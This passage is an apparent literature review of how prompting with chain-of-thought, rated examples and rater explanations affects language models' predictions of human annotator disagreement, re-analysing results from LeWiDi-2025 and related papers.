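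The strongest warning about CoT on social questions came from Shaikh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On Second Thought, Let's Not Think Step by Step!* They added "Let's think step by step" to questions for three versions of GPT-3. Some questions invited a stereotype. In one, a Mormon man and a Hindu man are talking about their families, and the model must say which has more than one wife. The right answer is that there isn't enough information, but with CoT a model reasoned that Mormonism allows polygamy and chose the Mormon man. CoT lowered the share of unbiased answers by an average of 8.8 percentage points across the three models.

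The averages hide large differences between the three models. The newest, text-davinci-003, had received improved reinforcement learning and was the closest to a present-day RLHF model. CoT made it less biased in three of six stereotype tests, more biased in two, and made no difference in the other. On 200 harmful questions, however, CoT reduced the share of its responses that discouraged the harmful act from 78% to 25%. The two older models discouraged harm less than 20% of the time even without CoT, so their rates had less room to fall.

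Later results on bias are more reassuring. Madur included ten scenarios, each in three versions that differed in details such as a person's race or religion. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave inconsistent verdicts on three of the ten with reasoning off and on only one with reasoning on. GPT-5.5 went from two to one, and none of the five models became less consistent. The test is small and can't show which groups an inconsistent model treats more harshly.

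Zhang and colleagues used a moderation tool to check the models' reasoning traces for offensive language. On Value Kaleidoscope, it flagged 7.75% of Llama's traces before training and 10.05% after RLVR, nearly all for violence. On OpinionQA, it flagged almost none. Neither of these later studies asked the models for help with anything dangerous, so they don't show whether step-by-step prompting still weakens refusals as it did in text-davinci-003.

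## Rated examples in the prompt, with and without reasoning

A prompt can also show a model how people answered other items. For Steve's "hi", it could include five other conversations, each with the share of raters who found the reply sarcastic, to show how raters split. Or it could include twenty conversations scored by rater A813 alone, to show that person's habits. These two kinds of examples have had quite different effects.

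### Five examples of how raters split

Ni and colleagues ran every prompt in their study with and without five rated examples. They balanced the examples to avoid pushing predictions in one direction. In the hate speech prompt, the shares of raters who called the five posts hateful were 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%.

Adding rated examples to the prompt made predictions worse more often than better. The 75 comparisons covered five model sizes, five questions and three reasoning setups (RLHF models with CoT, RLHF models without CoT, and RLVR models). Prompts with examples did better in 45.3% of comparisons on VarCorr, 41.3% on the gap for random items, 37.3% on the gap for high-disagreement items and 30.7% on majority-label F1. All of these results except the one for VarCorr were statistically significant.

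The overall figures hide large differences between the questions. The table shows how often prompts with examples won, in percent.

| Question | VarCorr | Gap, random items | Gap, high-disagreement items |
|---|---|---|---|
| More helpful answer (HelpSteer2) | 26.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hate speech (Gab) | 80.0 | 80.0 | 53.3 |
| Positive emotion | 53.3 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| Negative emotion | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53.3 |
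| Ambiguous emotion | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |

(The paper's text doesn't always match these figures. It names positive emotion as one of the questions where examples did harm, but the harm was on ambiguous emotion. Its conclusion also lists examples among the methods that improve disagreement modeling, although they lost overall on all four measures.)

Ni and colleagues say they can't explain why examples help on some questions and not on others. For hate speech, the examples may help by showing what raters count as hateful. Two of the five posts attack "the left" or liberals, and 100% of raters called one hateful and 75% the other. DeepSeek-R1 tended to assume that "the left" didn't count as a protected group, and these two posts show that raters often disagreed with that assumption. What makes a chatbot's answer more helpful depends much more on the user's question, so five unrelated pairs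 of answers may teach a model very little.

Examples can also misrepresent how common each label is. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) compared models' overall mix of predicted labels with the true mix on MNLI, a set of inference questions. For Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, the match was closer with no example than with one, whichever label the example had. That test had one correct label per item, but the same could happen with rater distributions. Ni and colleagues' balanced set implies that half of all ratings are "hateful", which is far too high for a typical sample of posts.

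### Whether examples strengthen the effect of CoT

If examples amplified the benefit of CoT, the difference between scores with and without CoT would be larger when the prompt included examples. Ni and colleagues don't report this comparison, so the averages below are new calculations from their published scores. They cover the five RLHF models and all five questions, and each arrow goes from the score without CoT to the score with it.

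| Measure | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| VarCorr (higher is better) | 0.224 → 0.235 | 0.189 → 0.228 |
| Gap, random items (lower is better) | 0.254 → 0.235 | 0.263 → 0.243 |
| Gap, high-disagreement items (lower is better) | 0.260 → 0.211 | 0.242 → 0.238 |
| Majority-label F1 (higher is better) | 0.524 → 0.538 | 0.521 → 0.545 |

On high-disagreement items, where CoT had helped most, the examples almost eliminated its benefit. CoT reduced the gap by 0.049 without examples and by only 0.004 with them. Even without HelpSteer2, where examples always did harm, the benefit falls from 0.055 to 0.004.

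The examples reduced the gap in 15 of 25 comparisons when the models answered immediately, but in only 5 of 25 when they used CoT. With CoT, adding examples raised the average gap from 0.211 to 0.238. CoT without examples gave the best results on these items.

On VarCorr, by contrast, the benefit of CoT grew from 0.011 to 0.038 when examples were added, mostly because the examples lowered the scores of immediate answers and CoT recovered much of the loss. Even with CoT, the models scored slightly lower with examples than without them. More than half of the loss in immediate answers came from the smallest model, Tülu 3.1 8B, whose average VarCorr fell from 0.152 to 0.057.

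Hate speech is the only question on which the VarCorr benefit of CoT grew when examples were added and the combination of CoT and examples also scored best. Here too, the growth depends on Tülu. For the other four models, examples raised VarCorr by about 0.03 with or without CoT, and CoT raised it by less than 0.01 with or without examples.

Ni and colleagues conclude that reasoning has a consistent effect with and without examples, meaning that neither group of prompts produced a significant result that contradicted the overall pattern. This is a weak test, because a benefit can shrink by 90% without becoming a significant harm.

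The shrinkage may occur because examples and CoT both push predictions towards the middle, so whichever is added second has less effect. This can't explain why adding examples to a CoT prompt made the gap worse, but the format of the examples might. Each example shows a post followed directly by a number, while the CoT instruction asks for careful reasoning first. A model that copies the examples may reason less, or rely less on its reasoning when it picks a number. Comparing the lengths of the reasoning traces would be a simple first check, but the paper doesn't report them.

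None of these examples contain reasoning, so the closest evidence on examples that do is still the test by Lee and colleagues. In that test, two worked examples of reasoning slightly lowered PaLM 2's agreement with human raters.

### Examples and instructions in smaller chat models

*Seeing All Sides* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on five yes/no tasks in three languages. The prompts contained either no examples or one per label, and the models answered without reasoning. The table gives the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence from the raters in each condition.

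| Task | No examples | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (English) | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Offensive language (English) | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Abusive language (English) | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Sexism (Arabic) | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Irony (Italian) | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The effect of examples is mixed here as well, and the comparison is biased in their favour. Muscato and colleagues tried several ways of choosing and ordering the examples, so prompts with examples had more chances to score well. The improvement on Arabic sexism is large, but the test set had only 145 tweets with three raters each.

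No method of choosing examples was best for every task. Picking the posts that shared the most words with the new post worked best for offensive and abusive language. Picking the posts that raters disagreed on most worked better for English hate speech, and combining the two methods worked best for Arabic and Italian.

On all three English tasks, the model best predicted how raters split when the prompt gave only the majority label for each example. The researchers got the predicted distribution from the model's token probabilities.

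Muscato and colleagues also compared a standard prompt with one that said the task was subjective and asked the model to consider different perspectives. For hate speech about Brexit, the second prompt mentioned the perspectives of Muslim immigrants and of people from other backgrounds. The best prompts of this kind beat the standard prompt on all five tasks, with and without examples, so an instruction about perspectives can evidently help a model that writes no reasoning. That makes it harder to attribute Ni and colleagues' results to reasoning alone, because their CoT prompt also told models to focus on ambiguity.

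### One rater's own record

Examples helped far more in the system that won LeWiDi-2025, which put one rater's past labels in each prompt. Sorensen and Choi (2025), in *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025*, included as many of the rater's labeled examples as fit in 3,000 tokens, or about 16 for irony, 29 for sarcasm, 35 for paraphrase and 29 for inference.

One of their sample prompts shows what a model can learn from such a record. When Steve complains about his worst hangover yet, the reply "maybe try some selfcare" gets a 3 for sarcasm from the rater. When he talks about dinosaurs for an hour, the reply "anyways... next topic" gets a 1. This rater seems to distinguish rudeness from sarcasm, which a model couldn't infer from her age and gender.

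The system calculates a probability for each label the rater might give a new item, without reasoning first. Like the DeMeVa team, Sorensen and Choi predicted how a group's labels would split by combining the predictions for its members.

Sorensen and Choi then cut the record to a single example. The table compares the error in predicting individual raters' labels with the error from always guessing the most frequent label.

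| Dataset | Full prompt | One example | Most frequent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.316 |
| Sarcasm | 0.156 | 0.185 | 0.239 |
| Paraphrase | 0.119 | 0.216 | 0.362 |
| Inference | 0.270 | 0.321 | 0.345 |

Predictions of the group's distribution got worse too. The Wasserstein distance rose from 0.746 to 0.851 for sarcasm and from 1.20 to 2.27 for paraphrase. Of the eight comparisons, only the one for distributions in the inference data wasn't statistically significant.

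The large effect on paraphrase probably comes from differences in how the four raters used the scale, which ran from −5 to 5. According to Ignatev and colleagues, rater Ann3 usually gave unrelated questions a 0, where others gave negative scores. A model can infer this habit from a few of Ann3's scores, but not from the two questions alone. Sorensen and Choi's model still needed the examples even though they had trained it on these four raters' scores and identified the rater in the prompt.

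The paraphrase and inference examples included the raters' explanations as well as their labels, so cutting the record removed both. The irony and sarcasm examples had only labels, so the smaller losses on those tasks better isolate what labels contribute.

The kind of example is not the only possible reason for the difference from Ni and colleagues' results. The winning system also used three to seven times as many examples, and its model had extra training in learning from them. That model was built on the base (pretrained) version of Gemma 3 12B, so the system's success doesn't show how well an RLHF model would use the same record.

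People with longer records may not be easier to predict than people with shorter ones. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, tested 15 prediction methods on 46 datasets, though none of the methods involved prompting a language model. Predictions were worse for raters who often disagreed with others, but they weren't significantly better for raters who had labelled more items. This suggests that people with the most unusual views remain hard to predict even with plenty of data about them. The finding doesn't contradict the Opt-ICL result, which compares long and short records for the same people.

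### Do chat models learn less from examples?

A few English sentences with French translations in a prompt mainly elicit a skill the model already has. Examples can also supply information the model couldn't have had before, such as rater A813's scores, and the model must then change its predictions to fit them. *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) calls the ability to do this "in-context steerability".

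They measure it by giving a model a description of a task and a series of examples, often all from the same person. At each step, they check how well the model predicts the next answer from those before it. For multiple-choice questions, they record how often its top answer is correct. They also calculate the loss:

loss = −log(probability the model gave to the actual answer)

Suppose the next item is Steve's "hi", which A813 gave a 3. If the model has learned from the earlier scores and gives 3 a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69. If it puts nearly all its probability on 1 and gives 3 a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0. The final score averages the loss across different numbers of examples.

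Sorensen and colleagues compared the pretrained versions of Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B with the instruction-tuned versions, which developers have prepared for use as chatbots. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. Two of the seven gains were in predicting which chatbot answer a person would prefer, which is close to what such models learn in training. On eight tests of general ability, however, tuning raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. The tuned models could still learn from examples when the task had a right answer.

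Tuning worsened the loss much more than the accuracy. When Gemma predicted individuals' answers to the World Values Survey, tuning lowered its accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%, but raised its loss from 1.50 to 4.10. That is roughly the difference between giving the person's actual answer a 22% chance and giving it less than 2%. The tuned model was far more confident when it was wrong. Llama's loss rose less, from 1.57 to 1.76.

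Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give models strong priors that examples can't easily override, or that it trains them too heavily on tasks with one right answer. This might help explain why examples helped the RLHF models so little in Ni and colleagues' study. However, the loss depends on token probabilities, which often poorly reflect what chat models have learned about people, while Ni and colleagues asked for percentages. The drop in accuracy is therefore better evidence that chat models have trouble using examples than the loss is.

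Commercial training changes many things at once, so comparing finished models can't show which part caused the damage. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, ran a more controlled experiment. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one side of a cultural value, such as individualism over collectivism, then told the models to answer from the opposite side. The models could do this easily before training but got worse at it as training continued. This happened with supervised fine-tuning on all three models, with RLHF on Llama and with direct preference optimization on GPT-4.1 mini.

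In all but a small share of their failures, the models could no longer tell which answer belonged to the opposing view. When Dierking and colleagues retrained Llama to recognise which answer fitted which side, its ability to follow instructions for either side rose from near zero to over 90%, though it still mostly favoured the trained side when the prompt named no perspective. The recovery suggests that recognising a view and answering from it are linked, but doesn't prove that the models stopped following the instructions because they could no longer recognise the view. The experiment used instructions instead of examples, and its training was more one-sided than a real chatbot's. Even so, it shows that preference training can cause this kind of loss and that developers can reverse much of it.

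Spectrum Tuning is another attempt to avoid the problem. It trains a pretrained model on tasks in which answers vary, such as predicting people's opinions or random draws from a distribution. Sorensen and colleagues took the tasks from a collection of more than 90 and kept some of the collection for testing. Each training sequence contains a series of examples in random order, and the model learns only to predict the answers. On new multiple-choice tasks, the tuned model was at least as accurate as the pretrained model in 13 of 15 comparisons and had a lower loss in 14. Sorensen and Choi used an early version of the method in their winning system, but it made a significant difference only on irony, where it lowered the error for individual raters from 0.303 to 0.289.

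Chat models can still make good use of a rater's past scores. Ignatev and colleagues prompted ordinary chat models with ten of a rater's scores and came second on sarcasm, with an error of 0.172 against the winners' 0.156. The pretrained Gemma 3 12B scored 0.192 without extra training, and the 27B version scored 0.176.

None of these tests let a model reason before it predicted a rater's label. The closest substitute is Kinzinger and Hartmann's survey experiment, in which reasoning made Gemma 4 slightly better at telling people apart when the prompt contained their earlier answers. Kinzinger and Hartmann didn't test Gemma 4 without those answers, so it is unclear whether they made reasoning more useful.

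## The test of short explanations in rated examples

The idea that a rater's short explanation can act like a reasoning example comes from one comparison by the DeMeVa team. They gave models ten of a rater's past labels, with or without the rater's reasons, and compared the predictions. Adding the explanations usually improved predictions of individual labels slightly, but it made the predicted distributions worse almost as often as better. Only GPT-4o showed the pattern the team called amplification.

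### Two datasets with written reasons

Only two of the four datasets in the competition contain rater explanations. For the paraphrase dataset, four raters scored 500 pairs of Quora questions from −5 to 5 for how closely one question paraphrased the other, and added a short reason for each score. They sometimes disagreed sharply. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", the scores were −1, −3, 5 and 4.

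The reasons can be very short. In a prompt printed by Sorensen and Choi, a rater compared two questions about what new employees should know on their first day, one at Exact Sciences and one at Garmin. The rater gave the pair a −1 and wrote, "The companies are different."

The second dataset, VariErrNLI, comes from *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), in which four raters relabelled 500 inference items and explained every label. When asked whether "yeah i can believe that" implies "I agree with what you said," two chose entailment and two chose neutral. Chew and colleagues point out that the raters wrote their explanations while labelling, rather than justifying their labels afterwards. Two months later, the same raters judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. The competition used only the first round, so its data may include labels that the raters later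 rejected.

The DeMeVa team tested their prompts on 50 items from each dataset, or about 200 individual judgments. They drew their examples from the training items, which gave them 400 past scores per rater for paraphrase and about 360 for inference. The same four raters scored the training and test items, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work for a new rater.

### From ten past labels to a distribution

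To predict one rater's label for a new item, Ignatev and colleagues first chose ten items from that rater's record. Their similarity-based method picks them one at a time, each time taking the item with the highest score on this formula:

score = 0.7 × similarity to the new item − 0.3 × similarity to the closest example already chosen

The second term keeps the prompt from filling up with near-duplicates. Suppose one candidate has a similarity of 0.8 to the new item and 0.9 to an example already in the prompt. Its score is 0.56 − 0.27 = 0.29. A second candidate, with similarities of 0.7 and 0.3 respectively, scores 0.49 − 0.09 = 0.40, so it is added instead.

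The label-matched method is the stratified sampling described earlier. It leaves out any label that the rater used only once and draws the ten items at random from a subsample with roughly the rater's usual mix of labels. Ten examples can't cover all eleven paraphrase scores, but they can show, for instance, that a rater rarely gives a score below zero.

The team then prompted GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3.5 or Llama 3.1 70B to learn the rater's habits from the examples and label the new item. At temperature 0, the model gave its most probable answer. The team repeated this for all four raters and counted the answers. If a model predicted −1, −3, 5 and 5 for the alien questions, the predicted distribution would put a quarter of the raters on −1, a quarter on −3 and half on 5. The real fourth score was 4, so a quarter of the raters would be one point off, giving a Wasserstein distance of 0.25.

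### Results with and without explanations

Each arrow in the table goes from the error without explanations to the error with them, and lower error is better. "Similar" and "matched" refer to the two ways of choosing examples.

| Model and examples | Paraphrase, distribution | VariErrNLI, distribution | Paraphrase, individual | VariErrNLI, individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, similar | 1.17 → 1.17 | 0.46 → 0.43 | 0.13 → 0.12 | 0.26 → 0.24 |
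| GPT-4o, matched | 1.25 → 1.12 | 0.44 → 0.38 | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.25 → 0.23 |
| Haiku 3.5, similar | 1.58 → 1.36 | 0.43 → 0.44 | 0.15 → 0.13 | 0.26 → 0.24 |
| Haiku 3.5, matched | 1.47 → 1.35 | 0.42 → 0.45 | 0.16 → 0.15 | 0.27 → 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1, similar | 1.41 → 1.35 | 0.44 → 0.46 | 0.14 → 0.14 | 0.24 → 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1, matched | 1.38 → 1.39 | 0.36 → 0.44 | 0.15 → 0.14 | 0.22 → 0.25 |

For paraphrases, the distribution error is the Wasserstein distance, in points on the scale. The individual error is the average distance between the predicted score and the rater's score, divided by the scale's 10-point range. VariErrNLI let raters choose more than one label, so the competition treated entailment, neutral and contradiction as three separate yes/no decisions. The individual error is the share of those decisions that the model got wrong. The distribution error is the Manhattan distance,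 which for a yes/no decision is twice the gap between the predicted and actual shares of raters who chose the label. An error of 0.44 therefore means that the predicted share was off by 0.22 on average, or slightly less than one of the four raters.

Explanations improved 6 of the 12 distribution scores, left 1 unchanged and worsened 5. Four of the six improvements were on the paraphrase data. On VariErrNLI, explanations helped GPT-4o and hurt the other two models under both methods of choosing examples.

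The results for individual labels were better, with 9 improvements, 1 tie and 2 losses. Both losses were for Llama on VariErrNLI. Llama had the lowest errors in the table for that dataset when given matched examples without explanations, at 0.36 for distributions and 0.22 for individual labels, and no prompt with explanations equalled either score. GPT-4o with explanations had the best scores on the paraphrase data.

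The explanations also made little difference compared with what the models could do from labels alone. On the paraphrase data, always predicting the most frequent distribution gives an error of 3.23. The six prompts without explanations averaged 1.38, and adding explanations lowered the average to 1.29. On VariErrNLI, the same baseline gives 0.59, and the average rose slightly with explanations, from 0.425 to 0.433.

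DeMeVa's comparison was designed to change only the explanations, and its results were inconsistent. Leonardelli and colleagues, who organised the competition, write that explanations "consistently contributed to stronger performance" on these two datasets, and note that the three leading teams all used them. But those teams also differed in their models, training and examples, so we can't tell from their rankings how much the explanations contributed.

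### Individual labels and distributions

Ignatev and colleagues describe the benefit of explanations as "more pronounced" for distributions than for individual labels, but the counts suggest the opposite. Their impression may come partly from the units. On the paraphrase data, explanations reduced the average error by about the same amount for both, 0.09 points on the scale for distributions and 0.10 for individual labels. The second reduction is reported as 0.01 because it has been divided by ten.

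The team's description does fit GPT-4o with matched examples, the version they submitted to the competition. Its distribution errors fell by 10% on the paraphrase data and 14% on VariErrNLI, and its individual errors by about 7% and 8%. None of the other five combinations of model and example selection showed a larger percentage improvement for distributions on both datasets.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. On VariErrNLI, explanations improved Claude Haiku 3.5's individual predictions by 0.02 with either way of choosing examples, but its distributions got slightly worse. This can happen because mistakes about different raters cancel out when the team counts the answers.

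Predicting more raters correctly doesn't guarantee a better prediction of the group's distribution, unless the model gets all of them right. For example, raters 1 and 4 chose entailment for the item "yeah i can believe that", and raters 2 and 3 chose neutral. A model that predicted entailment for raters 1 and 2 and neutral for the others would be wrong about raters 2 and 4, but its 50–50 split would be exactly right. If an explanation then led it to the correct answer for rater 4, it would be right about three raters instead of two, but its predicted distribution would be 75% entailment, which is worse.

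### Whether explanations amplified the effect of matched examples

The team's claim about amplification concerns the advantage of matched examples over similar ones. Without explanations, matched examples showed some sign of this advantage. They gave better distributions for all three models on sarcasm and VariErrNLI, and for two of the three on paraphrase. They did worse for all three on irony, where the team expected little benefit because the method is close to random selection when there are only two labels.

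If explanations amplify this advantage, it should be larger when the prompt includes them. The table shows the distribution error with similar examples minus the error with matched ones, so a positive number means matched examples did better. Each arrow goes from the result without explanations to the result with them.

| Model | Paraphrase | VariErrNLI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.08 → 0.05 | 0.02 → 0.05 |
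| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.11 → 0.01 | 0.01 → −0.01 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.03 → −0.04 | 0.08 → 0.02 |

The advantage grew for GPT-4o on both datasets. For Haiku and Llama, it shrank on one dataset and became a disadvantage on the other. Averaged over the three models, it fell from 0.02 to 0.01 on paraphrase and from 0.04 to 0.02 on VariErrNLI. GPT-4o was the only model that showed the effect, although the team described it as notable "especially for GPT-4o".

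Even for GPT-4o, "amplified" overstates the paraphrase result. Matched examples did worse than similar ones before the team added explanations, so they had no advantage to amplify.

Matched examples and explanations might work well together because matched examples are more likely to include a rater's unusual scores, and explanations could show what prompted them. But the scores alone may reveal many of these habits. Rater Ann3's tendency to give 0s on the paraphrase scale is visible from the scores, and the models often imitated it. They never predicted a 0 for Ann1 or Ann2, who rarely gave one.

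### How much could be chance

The team report one figure for each prompt, with no significance tests or margins of error. A temperature of 0 removes most of the randomness in a model's answers, but the matched examples were still drawn at random, and a different ten could have given a different score. For the smaller models they trained in the same paper, they averaged three runs and reported the variation.

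Explanations won nine of the eleven comparisons, leaving out the tie. If they made no difference and each comparison were an independent coin flip, nine or more wins would happen about 3% of the time. But the comparisons aren't independent, because they all involve the same eight sets of judgments, one for each rater in each dataset, and each model appears four times. Many of the wins are also tiny. Four are differences of 0.01, the smallest the rounded figures can show. On VariErrNLI, a change of 0.02 amounts to about 12 of roughly 600 yes/no decisions.

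The competition's significance tests suggest how large a difference must be to be detectable with 50 items. Leonardelli and colleagues treated the top three teams on the paraphrase distributions as tied, although their errors ranged from 0.98 to 1.20, and did the same for errors of 0.36 and 0.45 on VariErrNLI. Explanations changed the errors on the VariErrNLI distributions by less than the difference between those tied scores. On paraphrase, only Haiku's improvement, from 1.58 to 1.36, was as large as the difference between the tied teams. These tests compared different systems, and a test of the same model with two prompts might detect smaller differences because its errors would be more alike. The team would have needed to run that test on the item-level scores.

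Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal*, later used the same two datasets and asked two small models to imitate each rater's labels and explanations. Accuracy rose and fell as the number of examples in the prompt changed. Qwen3 4B predicted 53% of the VariErrNLI labels correctly with five examples, 46% with ten and 53% with fifteen. A wrong label usually means two wrong yes/no decisions out of three, so a seven-point swing corresponds to a change in error of about 0.05 on the competition's scale. Explanations changed the error of DeMeVa's individual VariErrNLI predictions by at most 0.03. Larger models may be steadier, but the comparison is a reason not to read much into small differences between two prompts.

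Chen and colleagues included an explanation in every example, so their study can't show whether explanations helped. It does suggest why the paraphrase data might be easier to learn from. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of the four raters had written a label and its explanation. It was right 87.5% of the time on paraphrase and 56.5% on VariErrNLI, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of that difference comes from the scores themselves, since one paraphrase rater gave high scores 79% of the time and another gave low scores 59% of the time.

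Ignatev and colleagues are more cautious in their conclusion than in the passage about reasoning. They describe their comparison of prompting methods as "not yielding fully conclusive results", which also fits the evidence on explanations.

### Where the explanation goes in the prompt

The order of the score and the explanation in the examples affects whether a model reasons in writing before it answers. If an example reads "The companies are different. Score: −1," a model that follows the pattern will write a reason for the new item before scoring it, and the score can depend on that reason. This would be a very short form of CoT. If the example reads "Score: −1. The companies are different," the model will give its score first, so anything it writes afterwards can't affect the score. The explanations in the examples can still give the model information about the rater.

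The DeMeVa paper doesn't specify whether the team put the rater's explanation before or after the label. The "label explanation" slot in its general template contains the meaning of the sarcasm scale in the appendix's completed prompt, not the rater's reasons. That prompt asks for the label immediately, but the sarcasm data have no rater explanations, so it doesn't show which order the team used. Sorensen and Choi put the explanation after the score in their winning system, as did Chen and colleagues in their later study.

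If the paraphrase and VariErrNLI prompts also asked for the label first, the experiment tested whether models predict a rater better after reading that rater's reasons. It couldn't show whether the reasons changed how the models reasoned, or whether a model already using CoT would benefit from them.

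## Whether a short explanation works like a reasoning trace

Reasons can enter a prompt in three ways. Suppose we want to predict rater A813's score for Steve's "hi", again with invented explanations.

- An attached explanation follows the label of an example, as in "5, because the question mocks his clothes." A model that copies this pattern scores "hi" at once.
- In few-shot CoT, each example has its reasoning before the label, so the model writes some reasoning of its own about "hi" before it gives a score.
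- A same-item explanation is somebody's comment on "hi" itself, such as "The flat reply makes fun of Steve's enthusiasm."

These look alike on the page, but they can help a model in different ways.

| | Rater's criteria | Format to copy | Extra computation | Evidence about the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attached explanation | Yes | Label first | No | No |
| Few-shot CoT | Yes | Reasoning first | Yes | No |
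| Same-item explanation | Sometimes | No | No | Yes |

"Extra computation" here means that every word a model writes before its answer is another step on which the answer can build.

The DeMeVa team was comparing attached explanations with few-shot CoT when it likened short explanations to "more complex reasoning examples". Both can show what a rater looks for. For example, Ignatev and colleagues point out that rater Ann3's habit of giving unrelated questions a 0 also appears in Ann3's explanations. But only few-shot CoT makes the model reason before it answers.

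### What explanations add to examples

Examples in a prompt can help a model even when their labels are wrong. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six language models on prompts with 16 labelled examples, then replaced the correct labels with random ones. On tasks such as sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, performance fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points. The examples helped mainly by showing the models which labels were available, what kind of text to expect and how to lay out an answer.

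An attached explanation might help for equally shallow reasons, so a good test needs to compare real explanations with shuffled ones. But a model can largely tell from its training whether a film review is positive, whereas it has to learn a rater's habits from the prompt.

An explanation is most useful when the labeled examples fit more than one rule. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Reward Design with Language Models* using the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither player gets anything. The researchers invented users with fixed rules, such as rejecting any offer below 30% of the money or below $10, and asked GPT-3 to judge whether responses to 50 proposals suited a given user.

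A user who turns down $5 out of $50 might object to the small sum, the small share or any unequal split, and a short explanation can indicate which. When the prompt contained a single example, removing its explanation lowered GPT-3's labelling accuracy by 31.67% on average. GPT-3 also did well with ten examples and no explanations, presumably because ten examples rule out most of the wrong rules. The DeMeVa prompts had ten examples too, which may be one reason explanations changed their results so little.

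*The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) is the study that best separates the information in an explanation from the act of writing one. Ye and Durrett put human-written explanations before or after the label in each example, and the models answered in the same order. The table gives accuracy in percent on 250 inference items, with 32 examples in the prompt.

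| Model | No explanations | After the label | Before the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 175B | 44.0 | 43.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| InstructGPT | 56.8 | 59.4 | 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 75.6 |

The effect of an explanation depended on whether the model read it in the prompt or wrote it before answering. InstructGPT's accuracy rose slightly when it read explanations but fell 15 points when it wrote one before answering. For text-davinci-002, the strongest of the four models, reading explanations made almost no difference, and writing one first added 6.5 points. That gain is uncertain because the model's accuracy varied widely with the choice of examples (a standard deviation of 7.6 points).

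On a synthetic puzzle about who knows whom, explanations raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 72.0% to 81.1% when they came after the label, and to 86.9% when they came before it. The puzzle has one right answer, but *Seeing the Big through the Small* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment on inference items on which people disagree. In that experiment, GPT-3 did significantly better when it predicted first and explained afterwards, and over half of its explanations merely restated the sentences it had to compare.

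These models are old, and current ones reason much better. Still, an attached explanation and a reasoning example can have different effects, even when they contain the same words.

### Expert reasoning about emotions and morals

The DeMeVa team's analogy also depends on full reasoning examples helping with subjective questions. Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*. They used GoEmotions, with the emotions pooled into seven groups, and texts labelled for six moral foundations, such as care, loyalty and authority. Experts wrote the reasoning for the examples. Six chat models, including versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, then labelled 100 items from each dataset.

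For the moral texts, reasoning examples did no better than plain labelled examples. For emotions, they helped the smallest model a lot but barely helped the best models.

To find out why, the researchers shuffled the examples. Each example consists of a text x, its labels y and the reasoning r. In a normal prompt the three belong together, which the researchers write as p(x, y, r). They compared this with three shuffled versions:

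- shuffled reasoning: p(x, y) p(r)
- shuffled labels: p(x, r) p(y)
- everything shuffled: p(x) p(y) p(r)

Shuffling the reasoning in a sarcasm prompt would leave the yard-sale question with its label of 5 but might pair it with reasoning about Steve's hangover. This should change a model's answers if it learns from the reasoning, but have little effect if it takes the examples only as a signal to "reason about sarcasm."

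The smaller models' answers changed when the reasoning no longer fitted the examples, but the larger models' answers changed less. The larger models' answers to the normal prompt were closer to their answers to the fully shuffled prompt than to the human labels. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that large models have "reasoning priors", or habits of reasoning about emotion and morality that examples do little to change.

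That comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. A model's answers to two prompts will tend to agree because they come from the same model, and could do so even if good reasoning examples helped somewhat. A fairer baseline is how much the answers change when one expert's reasoning replaces another's, since both are valid. The researchers measured this too, and shuffling only the labels changed the answers about as little as switching experts did.

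GPT-4o mini's reasoning also suggests that it didn't ignore the examples entirely. On the emotion data, human readers found its reasoning sensible for 95% of items with the normal prompt and 89% with the shuffled one. On the moral texts, those figures were 99% and 81%, and the share of labels that followed from the reasoning fell from 87% to 48%. The model apparently learned from the shuffled examples that labels and reasoning needn't match.

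The tests are also small. With 100 items, an accuracy near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, so a modest benefit from reasoning could go unnoticed. And the models had to match one agreed set of labels for each item, not how raters split over the labels.

The group then considered whether the agreed labels were the problem. If different raters win the vote on different examples, the labels don't follow any one person's criteria, and reasoning written to justify them will be inconsistent too. In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors* (Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues, 2024), they therefore wrote separate reasoning for individual raters. Rater 01, for example, chose "authority" more readily than the others, even for texts that mentioned only one authority figure.

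With plain labelled examples, the models predicted most individual raters better than the agreed labels, but rater-specific reasoning brought no further improvement. This is the closest existing test of the DeMeVa team's suggestion, because the reasoning in the examples reflected one person's criteria and the model reasoned before it answered.

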